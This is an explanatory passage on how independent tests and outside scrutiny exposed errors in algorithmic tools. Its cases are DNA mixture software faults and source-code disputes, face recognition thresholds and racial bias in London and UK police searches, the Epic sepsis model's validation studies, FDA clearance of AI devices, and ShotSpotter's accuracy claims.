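### Two faults that outsiders brought to light

In December 2014 Queensland's health department, which used STRmix in its casework, reported a fault in the software to its developers, and the fault became public in 2015. According to STRmix (2016), it could arise only when an analyst assumed that one known person, such as the victim, had contributed DNA along with the suspect and at least one unknown person. Other conditions also had to hold, and the developers had never specifically tested that combination of conditions.

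The developers sent out a corrected version within a week. South Australia's laboratory checked about 17,000 past calculations and found 15 that met the conditions and moved in the defendant's favour when rerun. It reissued five statements. The largest change cut a ratio from about 13 million to about 500,000, and another fell from 2 to 1, meaning the evidence supported neither side. STRmix said it knew of no false positives or retrials as a result. Its statement gives no count for Queensland, where the problem was discovered.

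New York City's medical examiner's office wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and tested it on 439 mixtures. A state commission approved FST based on that study. The office began using the program in April 2011 but soon took it offline for repairs. It came back in June with a new function that ignored any locus where the population frequencies of the observed alleles added up to 97% or more. If a suspect's alleles were missing at such a locus, the program could discard evidence in his favour.

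The office did not report the change to the commission, and for years it refused to let defence experts see the source code. It used FST in about 1,350 investigations. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to show the code to one defence team, whose experts identified the function. IBTimes UK's *US judge makes source code for controversial DNA analysis software public* reported that Judge Valerie Caproni later made the code public at the request of the news organisation ProPublica.

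Matthews and colleagues then ran FST with the function on and off. The function removed data from 104 of the office's own 439 test mixtures, or 24%. They compared 40 of those mixtures with 700 non-contributors and found that the function shifted results towards false inclusion. Several of the researchers were defence lawyers or experts who had worked for defendants, but they found no sign that the office had meant to harm anyone. An official there said the change did not need the commission's review because it had not affected the program's method. That is hard to accept, since the change altered the data used for nearly a quarter of the validation samples.

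### The dispute over source code

In *New Jersey v. Pickett*, the defence asked to inspect TrueAllele's source code before the judge decided whether a jury could hear its results. The trial judge refused, but on 3 February 2021 an appeals court reversed that decision and required disclosure under a protective order limiting who may see the code and what they may do with it. The court noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers supporting TrueAllele and had advised on the seventh.

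Prosecutors Suarez and Elson asked the court to reconsider, arguing in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration* that testing finds faults in DNA software and that reading code does not. They cited a paper by Buckleton and other STRmix developers, who knew of no documented case of code review discovering a coding error. The developers also wrote that testing had first exposed FST's hidden function, which they called minor, and that the code merely confirmed it. Suarez and Elson added that New York's DNA oversight committee had rejected complaints about FST, and that courts in Ohio and Virginia had accepted TrueAllele after hearing experts from both sides.

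Developers also say that their code is a trade secret. Cybergenetics offers to let defendants test TrueAllele for free, so they could try it on known samples but not see how it works. Matthews and colleagues answer that a defendant's right to examine the evidence should outweigh a company's commercial interest. They add that some developers have resisted inspection even under a protective order. Such an order seems to meet most of the commercial objection, since a defence expert bound by it can't pass the code to a competitor.

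A month after *Pickett*, in *United States v. Gissantaner*, a federal appeals court reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude a STRmix result from a gun case. The suspect's share of the three-person mixture was about 7%, far below PCAST's 20%. The appeals court relied on existing validation to decide that STRmix's record was good enough for a jury to hear the result. *Pickett* was about what the defence could inspect before a judge decided whether to admit such a result.

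The prosecutors' argument from past discoveries is weak, because outsiders will find few faults in code they aren't allowed to read. Reading the code can show whether a program does what its published description says, and whether the version used in a case is the one that was validated. It would not show how often alleles drop out of real samples, or how often the program gives high likelihood ratios to people whose DNA isn't in the sample. Only tests on samples with known contributors will expose a bad model that the program implements correctly.

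Testing finds only the faults that its samples trigger. Riman and colleagues never told the programs to assume a known contributor, so a study with their design would have missed the Queensland fault no matter how many mixtures it included. Many coding errors are also too small for a test to catch. If a contributor's likelihood ratio should be 1 million but the program reports 10 million, the result still counts as a correct inclusion.

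Both kinds of check must be repeated when the program changes. By May 2024, STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* listed fifteen coding faults that had affected the reported ratio. One, which arose in very long calculations, could give a true contributor a ratio below 1. The developers fixed it in version 2.3 but accidentally reintroduced it in later versions while making the code more efficient.

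## Face recognition: government laboratory tests and police use

NIST tests face recognition programs itself, whereas its review of DNA mixture software had to rely on data that developers and laboratories had published. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen and posts the results online. The best programs do extremely well. But NIST tests only the program, and whether police stop the right person also depends on the photograph, the settings and the officers.

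### Thresholds and database size

A face recognition program converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to get a similarity score. A one-to-one comparison checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A one-to-many search compares one photograph with every photograph in a database or watchlist. Police mostly run one-to-many searches, using either a still picture after a crime or a live camera in the street.

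The program reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the organisation using the system can set. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more misses. The score is not the probability that the two images show the same person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* notes that some developers score from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, so a threshold that suits one program is meaningless for another.

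At a fixed threshold, a bigger database usually means more false matches, because each search compares the face with more strangers. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and N is the number of people in the database, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − f)^N, or roughly N × f when that product is small. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's work, gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and a program that falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million. Each honest visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day would set off about five false alarms, or about fifty if the list had 5,000 cheats. In a database of 19 million photographs, the same threshold would produce about 19 wrong faces per search.

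The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the database grows. Some programs don't follow the formula, and their false positive rate stays roughly constant whatever the size of the database, so a buyer has to measure the effect rather than calculate it.

Many police searches use no threshold. The program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight people are innocent, so Grother puts the program's false alarm rate at 100%. Only the person reviewing the list can prevent a false match.

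### What NIST measures

NIST's tests are free and open to developers anywhere, and NIST repeats them as new programs arrive. It treats each program as a black box and keeps its test photographs private, so developers can't tune their programs to them. Its tables list each program's miss rates, along with false positive rates by sex and region of birth. For one of these tables, NIST searched about 858,000 visa-style photographs against about 728,000 photographs taken at border crossings. Some of the people searched for were in the second set and some weren't, so NIST could count both kinds of error.

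In April 2025 the Japanese company NEC had the best result on searches of 12 million mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In 2023 the French company Idemia led with an error rate of 0.12%. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it was first in mugshot searches again, but gave no error rate.

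Grother illustrates the technology's progress with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, but programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily.

The 0.07% is a false negative rate. Someone who isn't in the database, or who is in it but didn't commit the crime, needs to know the false positive rate. A headline about 99.9% accuracy doesn't include that rate.

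A large study published by NIST in 2019 found higher false match rates among women, East Asian and African people, the very young, and the old. The gaps varied greatly from program to program, and some Chinese programs had low false match rates on Chinese faces. NIST advised users to "know your algorithm". That advice still holds, since the gaps remained in September's one-to-one results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

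In NIST's one-to-many table from December 2025, one program's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Another program's rate for any group was at most three times its rate for East European women. Part of the 200-fold difference is because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. If women are mostly mistaken for others from their own region, this imbalance accounts for a factor of about 3.4, and the program accounts for the remaining factor of about 60.

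The number of false matches therefore depends on who is in the database as well as on the program. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from a second. The program falsely matches strangers in the first group once in 100,000 comparisons and strangers in the second once in 10 million. If police ran a thousand searches from each group for people who aren't in the database, they would get about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second. So a group with more than its share of custody photographs will have more false matches, even if the program is equally accurate for everyone. NIST can't measure this effect for a police force because it doesn't have the force's database.

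### The London trials: 0.1% or 81%

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition. Cameras scanned people walking past and alerted officers when a face resembled one on a watchlist. Researchers from the University of Essex, with outside funding, observed the last six trials from the control rooms and on the street. The watchlists held between 306 and 2,401 people.

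*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) analysed 42 alerts. Officers compared the pictures and dismissed 16 alerts. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd and checked the identity of 22. The system had matched eight of these people to the watchlist correctly and 14 incorrectly.

The police divided the number of false alerts by the number of faces the cameras had scanned and gave an error rate of about 0.1%. Newspapers reported that the system was wrong 81% of the time, a figure that can describe the same trials.

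| What counts as an error | Out of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | Faces scanned | 30 / about 30,000 | 0.1% |
| Alerts that officers dismissed | All alerts | 16 / 42 | 38% |
| Alerts not confirmed as correct | All alerts | 34 / 42 | 81% |
| Wrong person stopped | Completed identity checks | 14 / 22 | 64% |

The first row counts the 14 mistaken stops as false alerts, along with the 16 dismissed alerts, which are assumed to be false. The total of 30,000 faces is calculated from the police's 0.1% figure and is not a published count, though these cameras often scan thousands of faces an hour.

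The 38% figure follows the method that reviewers used for similar trials in South Wales, which counted an alert as false if the officers watching the screen judged it to be false. This method is reasonable only if officers are good at judging faces, and in London they were wrong about 14 of the 22 people whose identity they went on to check.

The 81% figure overstates what the researchers established, because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers dismissed or the four who got away. If those 20 alerts had all been correct, only 14 of 42, or 33%, would have been wrong. The true share of wrong alerts lies between 33% and 81%, probably towards the upper end, since some of the dismissed pictures differed obviously in age, sex or race. Fussey and Murray wrote that eight matches were "verifiably correct", and warned readers not to conclude that only eight were correct.

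The 64% figure is the relevant one for a person the police have stopped, because it is the share of alerts that were wrong among people in that position. With only 22 stops, though, the long-run figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The 0.1% figure is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera. An officer who had heard only that figure might approach each person the system flagged almost certain that they were a wanted criminal.

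The police attacked the findings in the press, according to *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019). They had seen a draft and declined the chance to reply in the report.

These programs have since improved. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that in a more recent trial London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces with one false match, a rate of no more than 0.0002% per face. The police made no arrests directly from the system, and if the false match was the only alert, every alert was wrong.

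### The police national database

British police also search the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for matches to a picture of an unknown suspect. The search program came from the company Cognitec. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's counterpart to NIST, to test the program.

The results became public in December 2025. The table gives the false positive rates at one of the lower thresholds NPL tested, as reported in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* and a news report copied in the AI Incident Database.

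| People searched for | False positive rate | About |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Asian | 4% | 1 in 25 |
| Black | 5.5% | 1 in 18 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1 in 10 |

The program's error rate for Black women was about 25 times its rate for Black men, which was ten times its rate for white people. Separate averages by race and by sex would have hidden how badly the program did on Black women.

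The police had known about the bias for more than a year, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation with the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council had raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to council documents cited in Briefly's article of the same title. The Home Office and the council would not say which threshold was now in use.

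The forces were right to worry, because some of the lost leads were probably correct and a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many were correct. Counting leads treats a false match as a success, so a program scores better whenever somebody lowers the threshold. The police needed to know how many true matches they lost for each false one they avoided, and could have found out by running the same known faces at both settings.

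NPL neither makes nor uses the program, so it comes close to a third-party evaluator. But it did not control what happened to its findings. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Elected police commissioners also criticised the delay in publication.

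The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. NPL tested the intended replacement, from Idemia, before its introduction, which is the right order. But finding no statistically significant bias does not show that there is none, just as making no errors on a small test does not show that the error rate is zero. The size of the remaining gap, with its upper limit, would be more informative.

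In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that searches of stored photographs were still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's account, adds that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence, not evidence.

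### From a match to an arrest

Police and vendors reasonably argue that accuracy has risen enormously, that a force can set the threshold to suit the use, and that a match is only a lead for officers to investigate. The best programs are indeed far more accurate on good photographs, but a force may be running a much older program, and Grother lists the use of outdated programs as a risk. NIST also states that its results are not a certification, so a vendor's good ranking doesn't show that the version a particular force has installed is accurate.

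Photographs from a crime scene are often worse than visa pictures or mugshots. Grother describes a range of conditions, such as pose, lighting and sharpness, within which a program can be expected to work. Outside that range, a program may fail to recognise people, but it may also give high similarity scores to photographs of two different people. In one of his examples, an image of only 32 by 24 pixels produced a high score with a different person's face. The British inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

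If a search returns no candidates, the operator may be able to lower the threshold until it returns some. In Grother's example, a search at a threshold of 45 returns no candidates, but lowering the threshold to 42 produces two. A false positive rate measured at 45 no longer applies to that search, and the detective who receives the two names may not know that the threshold was lowered.

The claim that a match is only a lead depends on officers catching the program's mistakes, and they are unlikely to do this reliably by looking at the faces. Modern programs are far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired or untrained, although a person can sometimes rule out a match by spotting a small feature in only one picture. A search of millions of photographs also picks out the innocent people who look most like the suspect, which makes mistakes harder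 to spot. The FBI's researchers made their fingerprint test hard in the same way.

Officers can check a match much better with evidence unrelated to the face. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after a face recognition search linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. Vagle (2026) writes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that she had proof she was in Tennessee at the time and had never been to North Dakota. The manufacturer said that its system was "one tool within a broader investigative process" and that police had to corroborate its results. That advice was sound, but it doesn't ensure that officers corroborate a match, and only the deployer can check whether they do.

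A second piece of evidence can look independent when it isn't. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search using a poor still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but not seen the theft in person picked him out. The contractor's choice added almost no evidence, because the program had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video.

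Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a result followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold the line-up. The city also agreed to review cases back to 2017 in which officers had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

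## A hospital sepsis alert: the developer's figures and a hospital's own test

NIST can test a face recognition program on photographs it already holds. A program that predicts illness is harder for an outsider to test, because the tester must know which patients later fell ill, and hospitals keep those records. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis alert that their own hospital used and found it much less accurate than its developer had reported.

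In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it reacts to an infection. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing.

Epic Systems makes electronic health record software, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems were its customers in 2021. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hospitals had good reasons to switch it on, since they already had the software and federal agencies judge them partly on sepsis. The medical news site 2 Minute Medicine pointed out that hundreds of hospitals adopted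 the model without any independent validation.

### What the Michigan researchers found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays.

The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which shows how well a score separates two groups. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 30 and 8, and three without it score 5, 10 and 12. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, because 30 is higher than all three of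 the other group's scores and 8 is higher only than 5. The AUC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, which means that when a patient with sepsis was compared with one without it, the model gave the higher score to the patient without sepsis more than a third of the time.

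A nurse can't tell from the AUC how likely a patient with an alert is to have sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, or about 24 for every 100 patients it flagged. It also raised alerts for about 17% of patients without sepsis (the false positive rate).

Epic's figures were so much better partly because it counted sepsis differently. It identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control, and ignored scores that came after a clinician intervened.

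The timing matters because antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs. Doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order may look like a correct prediction, but it gives the doctor no new information. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. His account is fair, though generous to Epic, which had measured how well the model picked out patients whose sepsis doctors recognised and hospitals billed for. A hospital buying an early warning needs to know how well the model picks out patients whose sepsis nobody has recognised yet.

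### Testing Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said a hospital has to tune the model before relying on it, and should choose a threshold to suit the staff who get the alerts. A specialist team that wants to catch every possible case can tolerate more false alerts than a busy ward can.

That is true, but it can't explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. Hospitals could do little other tuning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the original model as having fixed weights, so a hospital could change when the alarm went off but not how the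 model ranked its patients.

The definition of sepsis is a better defence of Epic's figures. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's later model against three standard definitions, using the same patients and scores. The AUC was 0.85 with the definition that the Centers for Disease Control uses for surveillance, 0.89 with the one most common in research, and 0.94 with the one behind Medicare's quality reports. If the original model's AUC varied as much with the definition, this choice alone could explain a large part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

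The AUC was higher with the Medicare definition of sepsis, but only 6.8% of alerts were right, compared with 11.4% with the research definition. Fewer than half as many patients met the Medicare definition, so the base rate was lower.

Tests at other hospitals suggest that Epic's figures were achievable but not typical. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model in outside studies. The bottom of that range is slightly worse than random scores, and the top equals Epic's best result. A hospital that had read only Epic's figures could not have known where in that range its own result would fall.

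### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a new version trained on the research definition of sepsis, called Sepsis-3, which is based on failing organs and a suspected infection instead of billing codes. Each hospital can also retrain the model on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, but there was no publication in which outsiders could check those figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a video meeting with two Epic employees as its source for them.

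This time the developer's figures held up. Wong and colleagues, including two of the 2021 researchers, tested the new model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. The new model was better at every site and every threshold.

For each site, the researchers chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The sepsis rates below leave out patients whom the researchers excluded.

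| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | False positive rate | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 87% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 74% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 75% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 80% |

Most of the new model's alerts were still wrong, but the share that were right had roughly doubled. At the same detection rate, 86% to 93% of the original model's alerts had been wrong. MetroHealth had the lowest false positive rate of the four. Oregon's was three times as high, yet a smaller share of its alerts were wrong because sepsis was much more common among its patients than among MetroHealth's.

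It may be acceptable for 80% of sepsis alerts to be wrong, though the same share would be intolerable for fingerprint identifications, because a false alert takes some of a nurse's time while a missed case can lead to a death. But the table counts each patient once, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so repeated false alerts can take up more time. If every high score counted as an alert and had to come within 12 hours of sepsis to be right, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

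The 60% detection rate excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour as unreliable if the blood count isn't back yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all cases there in time. Excluding them has much the same effect as dropping inconclusives from a firearms study, since both remove cases on which the method gave no usable answer.

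The ground truth was imperfect too. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would count as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to alert would be scored as correct. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the tests that cause it to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change when the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, so the comparison doesn't measure how much alerts in general affect the diagnosis.

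Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem with a silent test at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in their study. For almost six months in 2024, the new model scored every patient, but clinicians didn't see the scores. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, and 89% of its alerts were wrong. A silent test uses real patients, so it doesn't need invented cases like those Houston's crime laboratory uses. But it can't show how staff would respond to the alerts, and none of these studies measured whether the model saves lives.

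### Why accuracy changes between hospitals and over time

The new model's AUC was 0.89 across all of Mass General Brigham's patients, but 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. A model can easily give a patient with a sprained ankle a lower score than one with failing kidneys, and each pair ranked correctly like this raises the AUC. A hospital that wants to use the alert on its wards should therefore look at the results for its admitted patients.

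The same effect probably explains part of the difference between the four health systems. MetroHealth and Emory had the highest AUCs, and half of their visits lasted about five hours or less. Wong and colleagues also think the model is better at spotting infections patients arrive with than infections they catch in hospital, which tend to arise in people with more complicated illnesses. Michigan and Oregon, which take the most complex cases, had more of those patients. The 2021 study covered only hospital stays, so the difference between its AUC of 0.63 and the new model's 0.82 at Michigan may partly reflect a different mix of patients. The comparison of the old and new models on the same patients is much better evidence of progress.

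Alert thresholds don't transfer between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's.

Accuracy can also change within one hospital. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations. The model may have become less accurate because COVID-19 patients differed from those it was trained on. Or the alerts may have been reasonable and the nurses too busy to respond, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. A count of alerts can't show which explanation is right.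 Dutta and colleagues looked for a week-by-week decline in accuracy and found none, but they looked at only six months.

### Why the check came from a hospital

Michigan could test the original model because it had deployed the model and so had both its scores and records of what happened to each patient. A group that didn't run a hospital would have had neither. Epic shares the details of how it developed the new version only with its customers.

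Michigan is also unusual among hospitals that use such tools because its medical school has researchers who know how to run this kind of study and build their careers on publishing the results, including bad ones. To run the same test, an ordinary hospital would have to extract millions of scores, decide which patients had sepsis and when it began, and have doctors check a sample of the records. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them locally.

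Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure a model's error rate precisely. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 cases between them in almost six months, or about 50 each. If a hospital with 50 cases found that the model caught 82% of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. The hospital could test for longer, but the model or the patients might change in the meantime.

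Even a hospital that measures the errors may not act on the results quickly. Michigan was still using the original model for its alerts when it installed the new one in late 2024, more than three years after the study came out. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, had the new one.

### What clearance of a medical AI device requires

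The original Epic model reached hospitals without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has cleared or approved many other medical AI products, but clearance does not establish how accurate a product will be in a particular hospital.

Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This takes some testing, but the FDA doesn't require a study that follows patients forward in time to see whether the device helps them. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product with little clinical evidence.

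Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for published evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered clinical trial, and companies had sponsored 32 of those trials. Twelve devices had a peer-reviewed publication from a trial. Three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most of the others measured accuracy or some other indirect sign of benefit. Radiology devices made up 78% of the total, and only 3 of these 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

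The title slightly overstates the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registry links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so they would have missed any trial not linked there. They also accept that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see. And a device without a trial on patient outcomes may still have a measured error rate. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes a separate study of 903 devices, in which companies had clinical performance studies for 56% of the devices at the time of clearance and none were available for more than 40%.

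Outcome trials would still be necessary even with better evidence of accuracy. A sepsis alert could be right every time and still help nobody if it always sounded after doctors had started treatment.

Missing information about clinical studies may be a warning sign. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that devices with no information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This doesn't prove that studies prevent recalls, because companies that run studies may also be more careful in other ways.

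### Accrediting the hospital as well as the device

Radiologists are trying to make local testing routine. In May 2026 the American College of Radiology, their main US professional body, adopted a standard for using AI on medical images. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), a site should test each product locally before using it, monitor its accuracy afterwards, and decide in advance what result would make the site stop using it. Buyers also need a prediction of a product's errors based on how common a disease is among their own patients. A developer's brochure can't supply this, but the College offers a calculator that does.

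On 1 December 2026 the College launched an accreditation programme built on that standard. It will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), and will check how each site selects, tests and monitors its AI, including some products that the FDA doesn't regulate as devices. This division of labour makes sense because the site has the patients and their outcomes, and an outside body checks that the site is monitoring them.

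Whether the programme works will depend on what the inspectors examine. If a site can pass by showing it has a committee and a testing procedure, the programme could end up checking paperwork, as the accreditation of crime laboratories did. The College calls its framework independent. It is independent of the companies that sell the software, but less so of the radiologists who use it, because they are the College's members. Tessa Cook, who chairs the College's informatics commission, writes that nearly 90% of members surveyed use some form of AI.

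The College's monitoring service, Assess-AI, collects results from many sites. It compares each AI finding with the radiologist's written report, which a language model converts into a simple label, and shows each site how its figures compare with national ones. A small hospital could not make this comparison alone. But the service measures agreement with radiologists, who can be wrong. If the software and the radiologist both miss a small bleed in the brain, the case counts as agreement. A radiologist who sees the software's answer before writing the report may also be inclined to agree with it, much as the second examiner in the Mayfield case confirmed a match he already knew about. A site could find out how often this happens by having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing either answer.

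## Gunshot detection: an accuracy figure built from customer reports

Unlike hospitals, which usually learn within days which patients had sepsis, police who answer a gunshot alert often never learn whether anyone fired a gun. SoundThinking, the developer of the widely used ShotSpotter alert system, nevertheless claims an accuracy of 97%. It calculates this figure from the errors that police forces report to it. The company, which was called ShotSpotter until 2023, says it works with more than 170 police departments.

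Cities disagree about the value of such systems. Cape Town stopped using ShotSpotter in mid-2026, ten years after its first trial, according to allAfrica's *Did Cape Town's Gunshot Detection System Work?* (2026). In December, Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract for gunshot detection, although Buchanan noted in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (2026) that there was little data showing that the technology is effective.

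### From a loud noise to a police dispatch

Outdoor microphones detect loud, sudden sounds. A bang reaches the nearest microphones first, so the system can locate it by comparing arrival times. Software filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire. A SoundThinking employee then listens to each remaining recording, looks at its waveform and decides whether to alert the police, ideally within a minute of the shot. Officers go to the location and look for victims, witnesses and shell casings.

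The human reviewers reject most of the sounds that the software classifies as gunfire. Over 11 months of 2021 in Chicago, they dismissed 648,332 of these sounds and sent the police 43,060 alerts, according to *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023). Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Chicago's county and wants courts to exclude ShotSpotter evidence until someone has established its error rates.

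SoundThinking says its reviewers must detect gunfire with 99% accuracy to complete their training. That may not be enough, because they must also reject about 650,000 harmless sounds. If they wrongly accepted 1% of these, they would send about 6,500 false alerts, or 15% of Chicago's total. The company claims that only 0.5% of alerts are false. To achieve that in Chicago, reviewers could wrongly accept only about 1 harmless sound in 3,000. They may be that accurate, since many of the sounds are probably easy to dismiss, but a 99% score in training doesn't show that they are.

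### How an unreported error counts as a correct alert

SoundThinking paid a consulting firm to check its claim. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) gives an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, when the company sent 270,367 alerts. Errors include false alerts, missed shots and shots placed more than 25 metres from their true location. But an error is counted only if a police force reports it and SoundThinking agrees. Every other alert counts as correct. The FBI official who claimed one mistake in 11 million fingerprint identifications similarly counted every undiscovered mistake as a success.

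Suppose the system sends 1,000 alerts, 300 of them false, and misses no shots. Its published accuracy depends on how many of the 300 false alerts the police report.

| Share of false alerts reported | Errors counted | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 70% |
| 50% | 150 | 85% |
| 10% | 30 | 97% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

A much better system, with only 30 false alerts, would also score 97% if the police reported all of them, so no one can tell from the published figure which system produced it.

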